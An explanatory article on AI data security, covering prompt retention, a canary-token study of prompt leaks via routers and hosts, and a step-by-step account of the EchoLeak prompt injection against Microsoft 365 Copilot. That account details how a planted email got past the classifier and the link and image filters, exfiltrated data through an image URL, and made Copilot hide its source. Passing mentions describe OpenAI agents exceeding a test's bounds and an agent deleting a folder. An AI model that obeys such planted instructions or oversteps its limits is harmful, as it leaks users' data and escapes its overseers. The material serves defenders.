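# The security of data held by AI systems, and the danger to the public when AI systems are hijacked or go wrong

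## What AI systems hold, what they control, and how attackers reach both

AI security is the part of computer security concerned with keeping the information in AI systems from people who have no right to it, and keeping the systems themselves from doing damage. Many of these systems run on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a program trained on text that continues whatever text it receives, which lets it answer questions and follow instructions. The prompt is the text that someone sends to the model. The context is everything the model reads before it answers, including the prompt and any files, emails or web pages.

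A model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an AI agent by connecting it to tools, which are ordinary programs that send email, run code or switch a device on or off. The developers' software runs a tool when the model's output includes an instruction to use it. An agent that sorts someone's mail needs access to the mailbox, and one that manages a house needs access to the heating and the locks. As an agent takes over more of a person's work, it has to hold more of that person's files and passwords.

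### Where an AI service keeps information

The most obvious data that AI systems hold is the record of conversations. An inference provider, a company that runs a model on its computers and answers requests sent to it, usually keeps some of the prompts and responses. OpenAI's developer documentation describes two kinds of stored data for its API, the connection through which other companies' software calls its models. Abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts and responses, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default, or longer where the law requires it. "Application state" is data that certain features save in order to work. Some providers offer zero data retention, a setting or contract term under which they promise not to store prompts and responses.

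AI companies tend to keep even "temporary" chats for a day or more. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit et al., 2026) audited the documentation of 30 AI products from 18 companies. Anthropic's Claude keeps incognito chats for 30 days, Google's Gemini keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, and the search assistant Perplexity keeps incognito threads for 24 hours. Google also keeps all Gemini API prompts and outputs for 55 days to check for policy violations. Sixteen of the 30 products let someone set how long data is kept, and only six let users refuse human review of their conversations. These findings come from the companies' own documentation. The audit did not test whether the controls work, and business contracts may include other controls.

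AI systems often store uploaded files and long-term memory alongside the chats. Long-term memory holds details from past conversations that the software feeds back into later ones. Kochar and colleagues built a small demonstration in which a user mentions being vegetarian and short of money, then returns another day to ask about restaurants. With no privacy setting in force, the assistant archives the first session, recalls it in the second and builds a profile of the user from it.

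Companies often add a search index of their documents for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages that match a question and copies them into the model's context. The index typically amounts to a second copy of the documents, so it needs the same access rules as the originals. A log that records each request in full can also preserve a conversation after the application has deleted it.

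AI systems also hold credentials: passwords, access tokens and the keys that let one program use another. A stolen chat reveals only what was in it, but someone who steals the key to a mailbox can use it again later.

Finally, an AI system holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists weights among the things attackers try to steal. Anyone who controls the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Attackers can also steal parts of a model without copying a file, as researchers showed when they worked out some of the internal structure of commercial models just by sending carefully chosen queries.

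### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify damage by which of three properties it breaks. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can see it. Integrity means that nobody has altered the information or the system's behavior without authority. Availability means that the system works when its users need it.

Vassilev and colleagues apply this scheme to AI, filing confidentiality under "privacy", and give examples of each property failing. Confidentiality fails when a model inside an email program forwards selected messages to an attacker's inbox. Integrity fails when a chatbot misreports its sources because it followed instructions on a web page. Availability can fail because of a single planted sentence that makes the model perform a long, looping task before it answers, or that says it is not allowed to use its search function.

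Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 37 papers on attacks that plant instructions in a model's input. They classed 30 as attacks on integrity, four on confidentiality and two on availability. These counts understate the risk of data theft, because attackers increasingly take control of an agent first and then use it for exfiltration, the movement of data out of a system to someone not entitled to it. When an agent runs physical equipment, a loss of integrity or availability can also injure people.

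### The path of one request

When someone types "summarize my inbox" into an email assistant, the application combines that request with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and a description of the available tools. It then sends this bundle, which does not yet contain any email, over an encrypted connection to an inference provider.

A request may pass through other systems between the client and the model. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for attaching verifiable signatures to model responses, lists gateways, software that inserts default or policy text, logging components and third-party intermediaries. One common intermediary is the API router, a service that offers several providers through a single address. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the router accepts the client's request, picks one of its own accounts at a provider, attaches that account's key, forwards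 the request and relays the reply. To do this, it has to end the client's encrypted connection and open a new one. The prompt, the reply and all the tool data are therefore readable inside the router, and the agent cannot tell whether the reply it gets is the one the provider sent.

Some router operators abuse this position. In a study of 428 routers by Liu and colleagues, cited by Kochar and colleagues, nine routers injected malicious code and 17 accessed the researchers' cloud credentials. (*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites the same study but gives 18 instead of 17.) Most of these routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, so the proportions may not hold for the services that large companies buy.

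OpenAI states that it encrypts content in transit and at rest, which protects data while it crosses the network and while it is stored on disk. However, the model usually still processes readable text on the provider's servers, and a log may keep a copy.

The model's first output is a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its settings, such as a request to fetch the latest 50 messages. The application runs the tool with the user's mailbox credential, adds the messages to the context and sends everything back to the provider. This second request passes through every intermediary again, and is the first to contain the user's messages. The model then produces either the summary or another tool call, in which case the process repeats.

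The application's developer, the provider, and whoever operates the tools or any router can all read some or all of the mail. Attackers can insert instructions at several of the same points, since a router or middleware can alter text as it passes. The mailbox is the easiest way in, because anyone who knows the address can send text to it without breaking into anything. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, involved an email containing such instructions.

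Data passes through more systems when agents delegate tasks. In an example from Kochar and colleagues, a user asks one agent to book a trip, and the user's name and travel dates end up with a travel agent, a hotel agent and a booking system. The user typically knows about only the first agent.

### One channel for instructions and data

An old-fashioned email program can display a message reading "forward all this to me" without acting on it, because it has no way of treating the body of a message as a command. A language model has no such separation between commands and other text. Software cuts all the incoming text, including the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email, into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and lines them up in a single sequence. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, given everything before it, then repeats the calculation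 with the new token added.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text that a model takes for instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the system, and indirect when the text sits in content that the model reads for its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply.

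Engineers have solved this kind of problem before. Callers could once control the telephone network by whistling tones into the line, until phone companies moved the commands to a separate channel in the 1980s, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for something like a name. The fix is to send the database its command and the field's contents separately, so that it never executes the contents. David C argues that no equivalent fix exists for current language models, and that there may never be one, because the models don't inherently distinguish commands from data.

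Developers try to supply the distinction by labeling each stretch of text as system prompt, user message or tool output, and by training models to give some labels more authority than others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports a test in which writing style counted for far more than the label. The researchers trained a classifier to predict a passage's label from the internal activity of an open-weight OpenAI model, then ran it on a conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the classifier gave the passages of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% without any labels, and 85% when the researchers labeled the entire conversation as the user's.

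Training has still provided some protection. When Ye and colleagues hid ordinary injections in a web page, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) was 0 to 2% for most of the models they tested. It rose to between 56 and 70% when the planted text imitated a more trusted source. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The gap suggests that the models had learned to recognize familiar attacks, which is weaker protection than a boundary that holds whatever the text contains.

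*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) proposed the first formal measure of how well a model separates instructions from data, and every model tested scored poorly. *ASIDE* (2025) tries to build this separation into the model's design by applying a mathematical rotation to the numbers that represent data, so that they differ from those that represent instructions.

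David C advises assuming that some injections will succeed and limiting what they can accomplish. This is the principle of least privilege, under which a person or program gets only the access its task needs. He endorses a simple version for language models, in which a model has no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. An assistant reading mail from strangers could then summarize it but could not send, delete or forward anything. The rule is sound, but it would prevent the assistant from doing much of what people want it for.

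### Four sources of harm

Attackers can also steal data from an AI company as they would from any other company, such as through a leaked password or an unprotected database. In these attacks, the AI system matters only because it holds the data. The usual defenses apply, including access controls, software updates and storing less data.

Hijacking means making an AI system act for an attacker, using the access its owner gave it. One method is prompt injection. Another is the adversarial example, an input deliberately altered slightly so that a model misreads it. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that image-recognition software took for speed limit signs. An attacker can also act before a model is trained, through data poisoning, which means placing material in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Developers gather much of that data from the open web, so an attacker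 can get material in by buying just a few of the domains that a published dataset links to. Poisoning can leave a backdoor, hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

A system can also do harm because its own operator wants it to. The operator may need a jailbreak, a request worded to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks and prompt injections can use similar wording, but an indirect injection often harms the model's user, while a jailbreak helps the user, usually by harming someone outside the conversation. Least privilege does little to prevent this misuse, because the operator decides what the system can access. Protection depends on the model's trained refusals, the developer's monitoring, and the defenses of whoever the operator is attacking.

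In a disruptive failure, an AI system exceeds or misreads its task without an attacker directing it, as when an agent asked to tidy a folder deletes it. Vassilev and colleagues leave such failures out of their catalogue, which covers only deliberate attacks. A filter that searches for malicious text would find nothing to block. Accidents and attacks can be hard to tell apart from outside. To Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the intrusion of July 2026 was a break-in, though the intruders were OpenAI's agents going beyond the bounds of a test.

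## Prompts after they are sent: a study that planted two million secrets

Someone who sends a prompt to an AI service cannot directly see who reads it afterwards. Between July and November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos tried to find out by sending nearly two million prompts with secrets planted in them. HD Moore, its chief research officer, led the work. He is best known for creating Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use to break into systems. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reported that intruders had breached three AI providers, that people had stolen prompts, and that some companies had ignored customers' zero data retention settings.

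Security engineers call a planted secret like this a canary token. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so any use proves that someone has read it. Each Dragos prompt carried its own web address and login credentials. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reported that the credentials included working keys to empty accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business.

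Researchers had already used the trick to study crime involving AI. In 2024, the security firm Permiso deliberately leaked an AWS key publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) reports that thieves found the key within minutes and used it to run a sexual role-play chatbot, which made more than 75,000 successful requests to language models in two days. Dragos, by contrast, put its keys in prompts that were supposed to be private.

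### How a planted secret traces a leak

The Dragos team sent each secret in only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, a summary of reporting by Ars Technica. When a stranger tried one of the keys, the team could look up which prompt had contained it, when they sent it and which route they chose. The stranger must have got the key from somewhere along that route.

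A router, a reseller and a hosting company may all have handled the same request, so any of them could still be the source of a leak. To narrow this down, the team sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers. If keys sent through one reseller keep reaching strangers while keys sent through another never do, and both resellers use the same host, then the host is an unlikely source of the leak and the first reseller is a more likely one.

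One provider rejected some of the stolen requests before the model ran, yet attackers still obtained the keys inside them. The model never answered these requests, so the attackers could not have taken the keys from its answers. Moore concluded that they were copying data where it entered the provider's infrastructure.

The team also tried to map the routes, using clues in error messages and in how different systems fetched images. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports roughly 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system that the researchers could not identify. For those routes, comparing resellers may show which part of the route is leaking but not which company is responsible.

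The method only detects thieves who use the planted passwords. It would miss someone who copied the prompts to read a competitor's source code and ignored the passwords, so the numbers that follow are minimums.

### Break-ins at hosting companies

The study found signs that intruders had broken into at least three companies that host AI models. Constantin reported that the earliest break-in dated from mid-July and that none of the companies knew they had been broken into until Dragos told them. In the largest break-in, attackers copied every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, which gave them a couple of hundred AWS keys.

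They tried some of the keys within hours. UA.News reports that they looked through storage and password vaults, tried to switch on AI models in Amazon's Bedrock service, and set up user accounts so they could get back in later. On November 1, the same attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for finding ways into computer systems.

The bait keys appeared in tens of thousands of calls to AWS. This figure shows how active the attackers were but is a poor guide to how many prompts they stole, since one script can make thousands of calls with one key. Dividing the number of stolen keys by two million prompts would not give a useful leak rate either, because Dragos chose where to send its prompts and ordinary customers would spread theirs differently.

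The breached servers were also handling real customers' requests. Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied those too. It has no direct evidence, but the inference is reasonable because an attacker who takes every request in a given period has no obvious way to take only the bait.

### How OpenRouter and the providers responded

OpenRouter, a popular API router, announced on November 22 that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's connection for one model). Dragos had flagged some of these endpoints, and OpenRouter included the others as a precaution. It also notified customers who might be affected, and said that nobody had breached OpenRouter itself.

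Reports disagree about whether anyone has officially identified the three providers. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, which draws on OpenRouter's statement and the news site BleepingComputer, names them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named them. It also reports that Together AI, Phala and Novita have published disclosures, but does not connect the disclosures to the removals.

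Whatever the answer, the three companies have described quite different failures:

- Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential for one of its GitHub repositories. An outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July.
- Phala said that an attacker had compromised a server handling requests for a DeepSeek model on October 21 and 22, and possibly until November 8. The attacker obtained application credentials from the affected machines.
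- Novita said that a routing mistake had sent some requests for models made by MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, to MiniMax's own service between May 28 and November 11.

Phala's dates fit the late-October theft that Dragos observed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the two are the same incident. Novita's account involves no intruder. If that account is accurate, the three providers that OpenRouter removed are not the same three that Dragos found hacked, contrary to what some headlines imply.

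After an incident involving another company, a fourth provider, Atlas Cloud, voluntarily withdrew its models while it completed security tests. All four providers advised customers to replace any secrets their prompts might have contained.

### Resellers that read the prompts

Other secrets leaked without a break-in. Several resellers on an AI marketplace could use standard logging features to view and keep customers' prompts, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. Moore concluded that some of them had recorded prompts and passed data to people who then tried to use the credentials.

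Companies have legitimate reasons to keep logs, such as finding faults, settling bills and investigating abuse, and some disclose that they do so. *Router*, an app listing for the finance software company Ramp's own AI router, states that the service records inputs, outputs and tool calls by default and keeps them for a year. Customers can switch recording off, but this doesn't delete existing records. Nothing suggests that Ramp misuses these records, but the listing shows how large an archive an ordinary intermediary can build up.

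A dishonest reseller can use the same features to collect passwords, and its customers would see nothing unusual. The danger is probably greatest in marketplaces that give each request to the lowest bidder, since a seller who profits from the data can charge less than one who doesn't. Like Dragos, the earlier study of 428 routers found that some operators used cloud credentials that researchers had exposed to them.

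### What zero data retention covers

In 2025, during a lawsuit brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer and API conversations indefinitely. The obligation ended on September 26. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order did not affect customers with zero data retention because the company had stored none of their conversations.

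People often confuse zero retention with a promise not to train on customers' data. As Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data* explains, a provider that never trains on a prompt may still hold it in a log or a cache, or keep it to check for abuse. (Training creates a separate problem, since attackers can sometimes recover private records from a finished model.)

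The three companies' accounts show where zero retention helps and where it doesn't. Together AI's intruder downloaded stored samples, which would not have existed if the company had stored nothing. At Phala, the attacker was on a server that processed live requests, so deleting each prompt afterwards would have made little difference. Constantin quotes Moore as saying that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." Novita's requests went to MiniMax, which was not bound by Novita's retention promise.

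Some customers can't get zero retention because Anthropic requires 30-day retention on its most capable models. Business Today's *Zero retention vs data logs* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicts that customers will dislike the rule but calls it essential for catching attacks that span several requests. OpenAI has instead proposed using automated software that looks for suspicious patterns across requests and sends the company only a limited warning about the type of risk. In August 2026 it was still testing this with early customers.

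Anthropic has already lost some business over the disagreement. A large US utility dropped its plan to test Anthropic's Fable model after the company refused to promise permanent zero retention, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. A utility has good reason to keep details of its power network off other companies' servers, but an AI company that keeps no records will find it harder to notice someone using its model to attack that network.

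### Opened links are weaker evidence than stolen keys

From July through October, a Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened the secret web addresses in more than half of the requests that Dragos sent to its models. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* identifies the laboratory as MiniMax. Among requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, the share was about two-thirds. Requests sent through some US hosting companies that resold the laboratory's models led to the same visits.

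Some of these visits may not be thefts, because software opens links for many other reasons, such as generating a preview, building an index or scanning for malicious pages. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, a practical guide to canary tokens, calls web addresses the noisiest kind for this reason. A visit made while the model is still answering may not break a zero-retention promise, which restricts storing prompts but not opening the links in them.

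Later visits are harder to dismiss. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a link that someone or something in China opened 24 days after Dragos sent it, and that several other devices opened afterwards. Dragos also traced one link to an internal company chat in China. Some system must have kept the address. This is good evidence that the prompt was retained, although it doesn't establish who decided to keep it or why.

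The higher rate among "private" requests is also ambiguous. The privacy setting failed to prevent the visits, but that doesn't mean anyone singled out private prompts. Such a setting can change which providers a router can choose from, and the remaining ones may have been more likely to pass requests on.

The use of the stolen keys is much harder to explain innocently. An automated scanner might test whether a key works, but that test doesn't require searching for more passwords or creating a new user account.

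### Large providers and the question of bias

The companies that the study caught were mostly hosts and resellers that customers reached through routers and marketplaces. The study does not show that every AI provider discloses conversations, as Techno-Science notes, and it offers little evidence about companies that buy directly from a large provider under a negotiated contract. Moore recommends buying this way when self-hosting isn't possible. If nobody used the canaries sent to a large provider, that still would not prove that its prompts were safe.

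Large companies can mishandle data too, as a smaller canary test showed in July 2026. The Hacker News' *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026) reports that a researcher known as cereblab examined the traffic leaving a computer running Grok Build, a coding tool from Elon Musk's company xAI. On a 12-gigabyte project, the tool sent about 192 kilobytes to the model and, through a separate channel, uploaded more than five gigabytes to xAI's cloud storage. In one test, the upload included a marked file that cereblab had told the tool not to open.

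Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the upload, because that setting only controlled training. The uploads stopped on July 13, after cereblab's first tests, following a change on xAI's servers. In cereblab's comparison, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex did not upload whole projects, though both send the files they open to their providers.

The two tests complement each other. By watching his or her own computer, cereblab could prove what xAI received but not what the company did with it. He or she did not claim that xAI had trained on the code or that its staff had read it. Dragos could observe misuse months later but had to infer much of what happened in between.

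Dragos sells security products and benefits when companies worry about their suppliers, so it has a reason to publicize alarming results. But Together AI, Phala and Novita, which had reason to play the problem down, confirmed that customers' prompts had gone where they shouldn't. Their confirmation makes the central claim, that prompts leak from some hosting companies, considerably more credible than it would be on Dragos's word alone. The findings about resellers lack a comparable admission.

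### From stolen prompts to other systems

A breach at Fireworks AI, another company that runs models for other businesses, shows how much an attacker can do with a few old prompts. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, Fireworks exposed an access key that the code editor company Cursor had issued to it. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding sessions from storage that the two companies shared. Most of the records dated from 2025, and a few contained passwords or keys.

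Those credentials gave access to several of Cursor's internal tools. On October 29, 2026, the attacker used another stolen credential to place a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. Up to 5,000 people received the extension, which tried to install a hidden way into their computers. Reports have linked the same Fireworks breach to data theft at Uber, which confirmed the loss of driver's license data, and at Notion, which makes note-taking software.

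The copied sessions all came from customers who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode. The setting apparently protected the customers who had turned it on, because their data was not in the archive. OpenAI's zero-retention customers escaped the court order for the same reason.

Some exposures take less effort. In 2025, researchers found an open server belonging to Vyro AI, a Pakistani maker of chatbot and image apps. Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* reports that the server was leaking 116 gigabytes of logs, including users' prompts and the tokens that kept them logged in. Vyro had left a database without a password, a mistake companies were making long before chatbots, so anyone who found it could have read the prompts and taken over accounts.

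Attackers also steal keys because access to AI models is worth money. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this "token jacking". Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat* reports that thieves sell the stolen access at a discount through intermediaries known as "transfer stations", and that some victims ran up millions of dollars in charges before they noticed. Software that connects to several AI providers is an especially attractive target because it may hold a key for each. Someone who buys discounted access from these intermediaries may also be sending prompts to criminals.

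### Which safeguards would have helped

Much of the remedy is ordinary cloud security. Companies need to put passwords on their databases, give each key as little access as possible, replace keys regularly and watch for unusual use. AI companies have often neglected these basics. The security firm Wiz examined 50 of them in 2025 and found that 65% had leaked working secrets on GitHub, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*. These measures might well have prevented the thefts at Together AI and Fireworks.

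Customers can reduce the damage by removing secrets from prompts before sending them. Filtering software does this by looking for text shaped like a known type of key. It is bad at catching ordinary passwords, because a password typed into a command can look like any other word. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that standard scanners missed many such passwords in settings files that Claude Code had saved. A filter for keys also won't recognize a confidential merger plan. Because an agent may send any file it can read, it is more dependable to keep valuable credentials where the agent can't read them, or to give it short-lived ones.

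Customers can reduce the number of companies able to read their prompts by choosing a provider directly or telling a router exactly which providers it may use. This would have kept them away from the dishonest resellers. It takes some effort, because routers attract customers largely by making the choice for them. Cybernews quotes Dragos's warning that if customers don't make the decision about where their prompts go, "the lowest price will make it for you." Any provider they choose can still suffer a breach.

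A company can go further and run a model on its own computers. The aerospace company Northrop Grumman runs open-source models on servers with no outside connection, according to Tom's Hardware. This removes the outside readers, but it is expensive and makes the company responsible for everything the provider used to do. In Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first* (2026), Jaushin Lee, whose company Zentera sells network security, calls self-hosting a "false comfort" for anyone who thinks it solves the whole problem. Lee has a commercial interest in that view, but Zenity Labs, describing the problem from the attacker's side, also says that self-hosted model servers are easy to find and often don't require a password.

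Hardware-protected computing, usually sold as confidential computing, is meant to let customers use someone else's servers without trusting the people who run them. The processor encrypts data in memory and produces a signed statement of which software is running, which the customer can check before sending a prompt. In principle, this can stop an intruder who controls the rest of the server from reading prompts as the model processes them. It doesn't protect prompts that a router has already decrypted on the way, or that the approved software writes to an ordinary log. Customers therefore need to know where their encrypted connection ends as well as what kind of processor the host uses.

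Canary tokens don't prevent any of this, but they can reveal a leak that would otherwise go unnoticed for months. The security company Thinkst offers a free service that creates them and sends an alert when someone uses one, and a business can put a fake AWS key among the files its agent reads. OpenRouter has adopted Dragos's method permanently, and will require the endpoints it removed to pass validation before they regain their zero-retention label. However, a provider could still pass a canary test if it secretly stored every prompt but never used the tokens.

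## EchoLeak: an email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company files

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. In June 2025, the startup Aim Security announced that a stranger could send an employee an email that made Copilot gather private company information and send it back, without the employee clicking on anything. The attacker needed only an email address, while the thieves in the Dragos study needed access to a company that handled prompts.

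### How the email worked

Copilot answers an employee's questions using retrieval-augmented generation, drawing on the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats, and the company's internal sites. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can add to the material it searches by emailing an employee. Ravia (2025) explains how Aim's researchers exploited this in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

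The researchers wrote an email containing instructions for Copilot, which would read them only if its search retrieved the email in response to a question. Such search software often turns each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. A short email on one subject would rarely match, so the researchers wrote a long one, divided it into sections presented as guides to topics employees ask about, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each. They didn't know exactly how Copilot's search worked, but in their tests it retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

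The model then read the stranger's email alongside the company's own material. The email's instructions told it to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and write that into the web address of an image. When the answer appeared on screen, the browser automatically tried to load the image, which sent the address, including that information, to a server. The attacker only had to read the server's log. According to *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public information (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the user would have seen what looked like a broken image.

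Anything in Copilot's context could leak this way, including the chat history and any documents it had retrieved. Ravia doesn't claim that the attack could take files that Copilot had not retrieved.

"Zero-click" is a fair description, but the user still had to ask Copilot something. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot reading the email while it scans the mailbox in the background, but in Ravia's more detailed account, the user's question triggers the attack.

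### The four defenses it got past

Microsoft's first defense against such an attack was a classifier, a separate program trained to recognize planted instructions and stop them before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by writing as if to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. Office email is full of requests to find things and send them somewhere, so it is hard for a classifier to distinguish planted instructions from ordinary ones. Ravia adds that developers lack good collections of real attacks to train classifiers on.

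The second defense removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, so that a user couldn't click on one with company data hidden in its address. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation with more than one way to write a link. Microsoft's filter caught links written the usual way but missed those written in a less common way. At this point the attack already worked, but only if the user clicked the link.

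Copilot also removed outside images, which are more dangerous than links because browsers load them without a click. This third defense had the same gap as the link filter.

The fourth was a content security policy, a list a website gives the browser of places a page may load content from. Copilot's list consisted mostly of Microsoft's own services, so the browser blocked requests to the researchers' server. But the researchers found a Teams service on the list that fetched any web address it received. The policy allowed the browser to send the image request to Teams, which passed it on to the researchers' server with the secret still in it.

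Copilot would normally have cited the email as a source, which might have made the user suspicious. The researchers prevented this by adding an instruction not to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons.

Only the classifier's failure is specific to AI. The other three are familiar web security mistakes. The filters missed an alternative spelling, and the list of trusted services included one that relays requests. Reddy and Gujral write that the defenses "failed under modest adversarial pressure", which may be too harsh, since Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss told Goldman that his team spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked.

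### Five months from report to fix

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, then found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral say the full repair came that same month. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim waited until the repair was complete before publishing its findings on June 11.

Gruss said five months was a very long time for a repair like this. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw being new, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

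Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, and Aim knew of none. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft's disclosure also ruled out exploitation "in the wild", meaning by real attackers. Microsoft is in the best position to know, because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service. But outsiders can't check Microsoft's claim, and the attack was designed to leave the victim with nothing to report.

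### Why the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10

EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in CVE, the public register of software flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, using a formula that combines an analyst's ratings on eight measures. The table shows Microsoft's ratings for EchoLeak, as recorded in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), and the number that version 3.1 of the formula assigns to each.

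| Measure | Microsoft's rating | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network: the attacker can be anywhere online | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None: the attacker needs no account | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Changed: damage spreads beyond the flawed component | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality loss | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity loss | Low | 0.22 |
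| Availability loss | None | 0 |

The first four numbers measure how easy the attack is:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The last three measure the damage. The formula first combines them:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

It then converts the result, using the version for a changed scope:

7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717

Finally, the formula adds the two parts and multiplies the sum by 1.08, again because the scope changed. This gives 1.08 × (3.887 + 4.717) = 9.29, which it rounds up to 9.3. Scores of 9 and above count as critical.

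Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave the same flaw 7.5 because they judged that the scope had not changed and that there was no loss of integrity. Changing their rating for scope alone would raise the score to 8.6. Much of the gap therefore depends on whether Copilot and the data it reads count as one system or two. This has no obvious answer because Copilot's purpose is to connect things.

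The score reflects that anyone could attempt the attack from anywhere and that the information lost could be serious, but it doesn't reflect how much the assistant can read. "High" is the top rating for confidentiality, so the score is the same for a company that has connected Copilot to a few mailboxes and one that has connected it to all its data. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another Copilot flaw, from October 2025, with the same eight ratings and the same 9.3 score, so a customer couldn't tell from the scores which flaw would have exposed more.

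The score also leaves out the likelihood of an attack, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA partly assesses separately. In June 2025, CISA recorded that attackers could automate EchoLeak but that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a simpler way to judge the danger. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an AI system is open to data theft when it combines three things:

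- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning anything an attacker could have written
- a way to send information out.

Copilot could read company files, read strangers' emails, and give answers that made a browser contact an outside server. Removing any one of these three abilities would have stopped EchoLeak, but removing some would have much greater drawbacks than removing others.

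Removing Copilot's access to private data would defeat the purpose of the product. Blocking untrusted content would mean keeping email from outside the company out of Copilot's searches. That would have stopped the planted instructions from reaching the model, but it would also have stopped Copilot from helping with a customer's complaint or a supplier's quote. An attacker could also still get text in by other means, such as a document that an employee downloads and saves.

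It's unclear whether customers could have made this change themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. But Aim Security's web page about the flaw, *EchoLeak*, states that companies can configure Copilot to ignore external email. Microsoft may have added the setting when it fixed the flaw, since Reddy and Gujral mention reports that its patches added such options.

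Blocking the routes by which data can leave is usually the least disruptive defence. If Copilot's page had blocked any image whose address the model had written, the zero-click attack would have failed, and users would have lost little. Microsoft would also have had to block every outside link to stop the version that needs a click. Willison reports that companies have usually responded to attacks like this one by blocking the route the researchers used, but he warns that the possible routes are "almost limitless". Even if data can't leave, a model can still follow a stranger's instructions, for instance by giving its user the wrong bank details for a payment.

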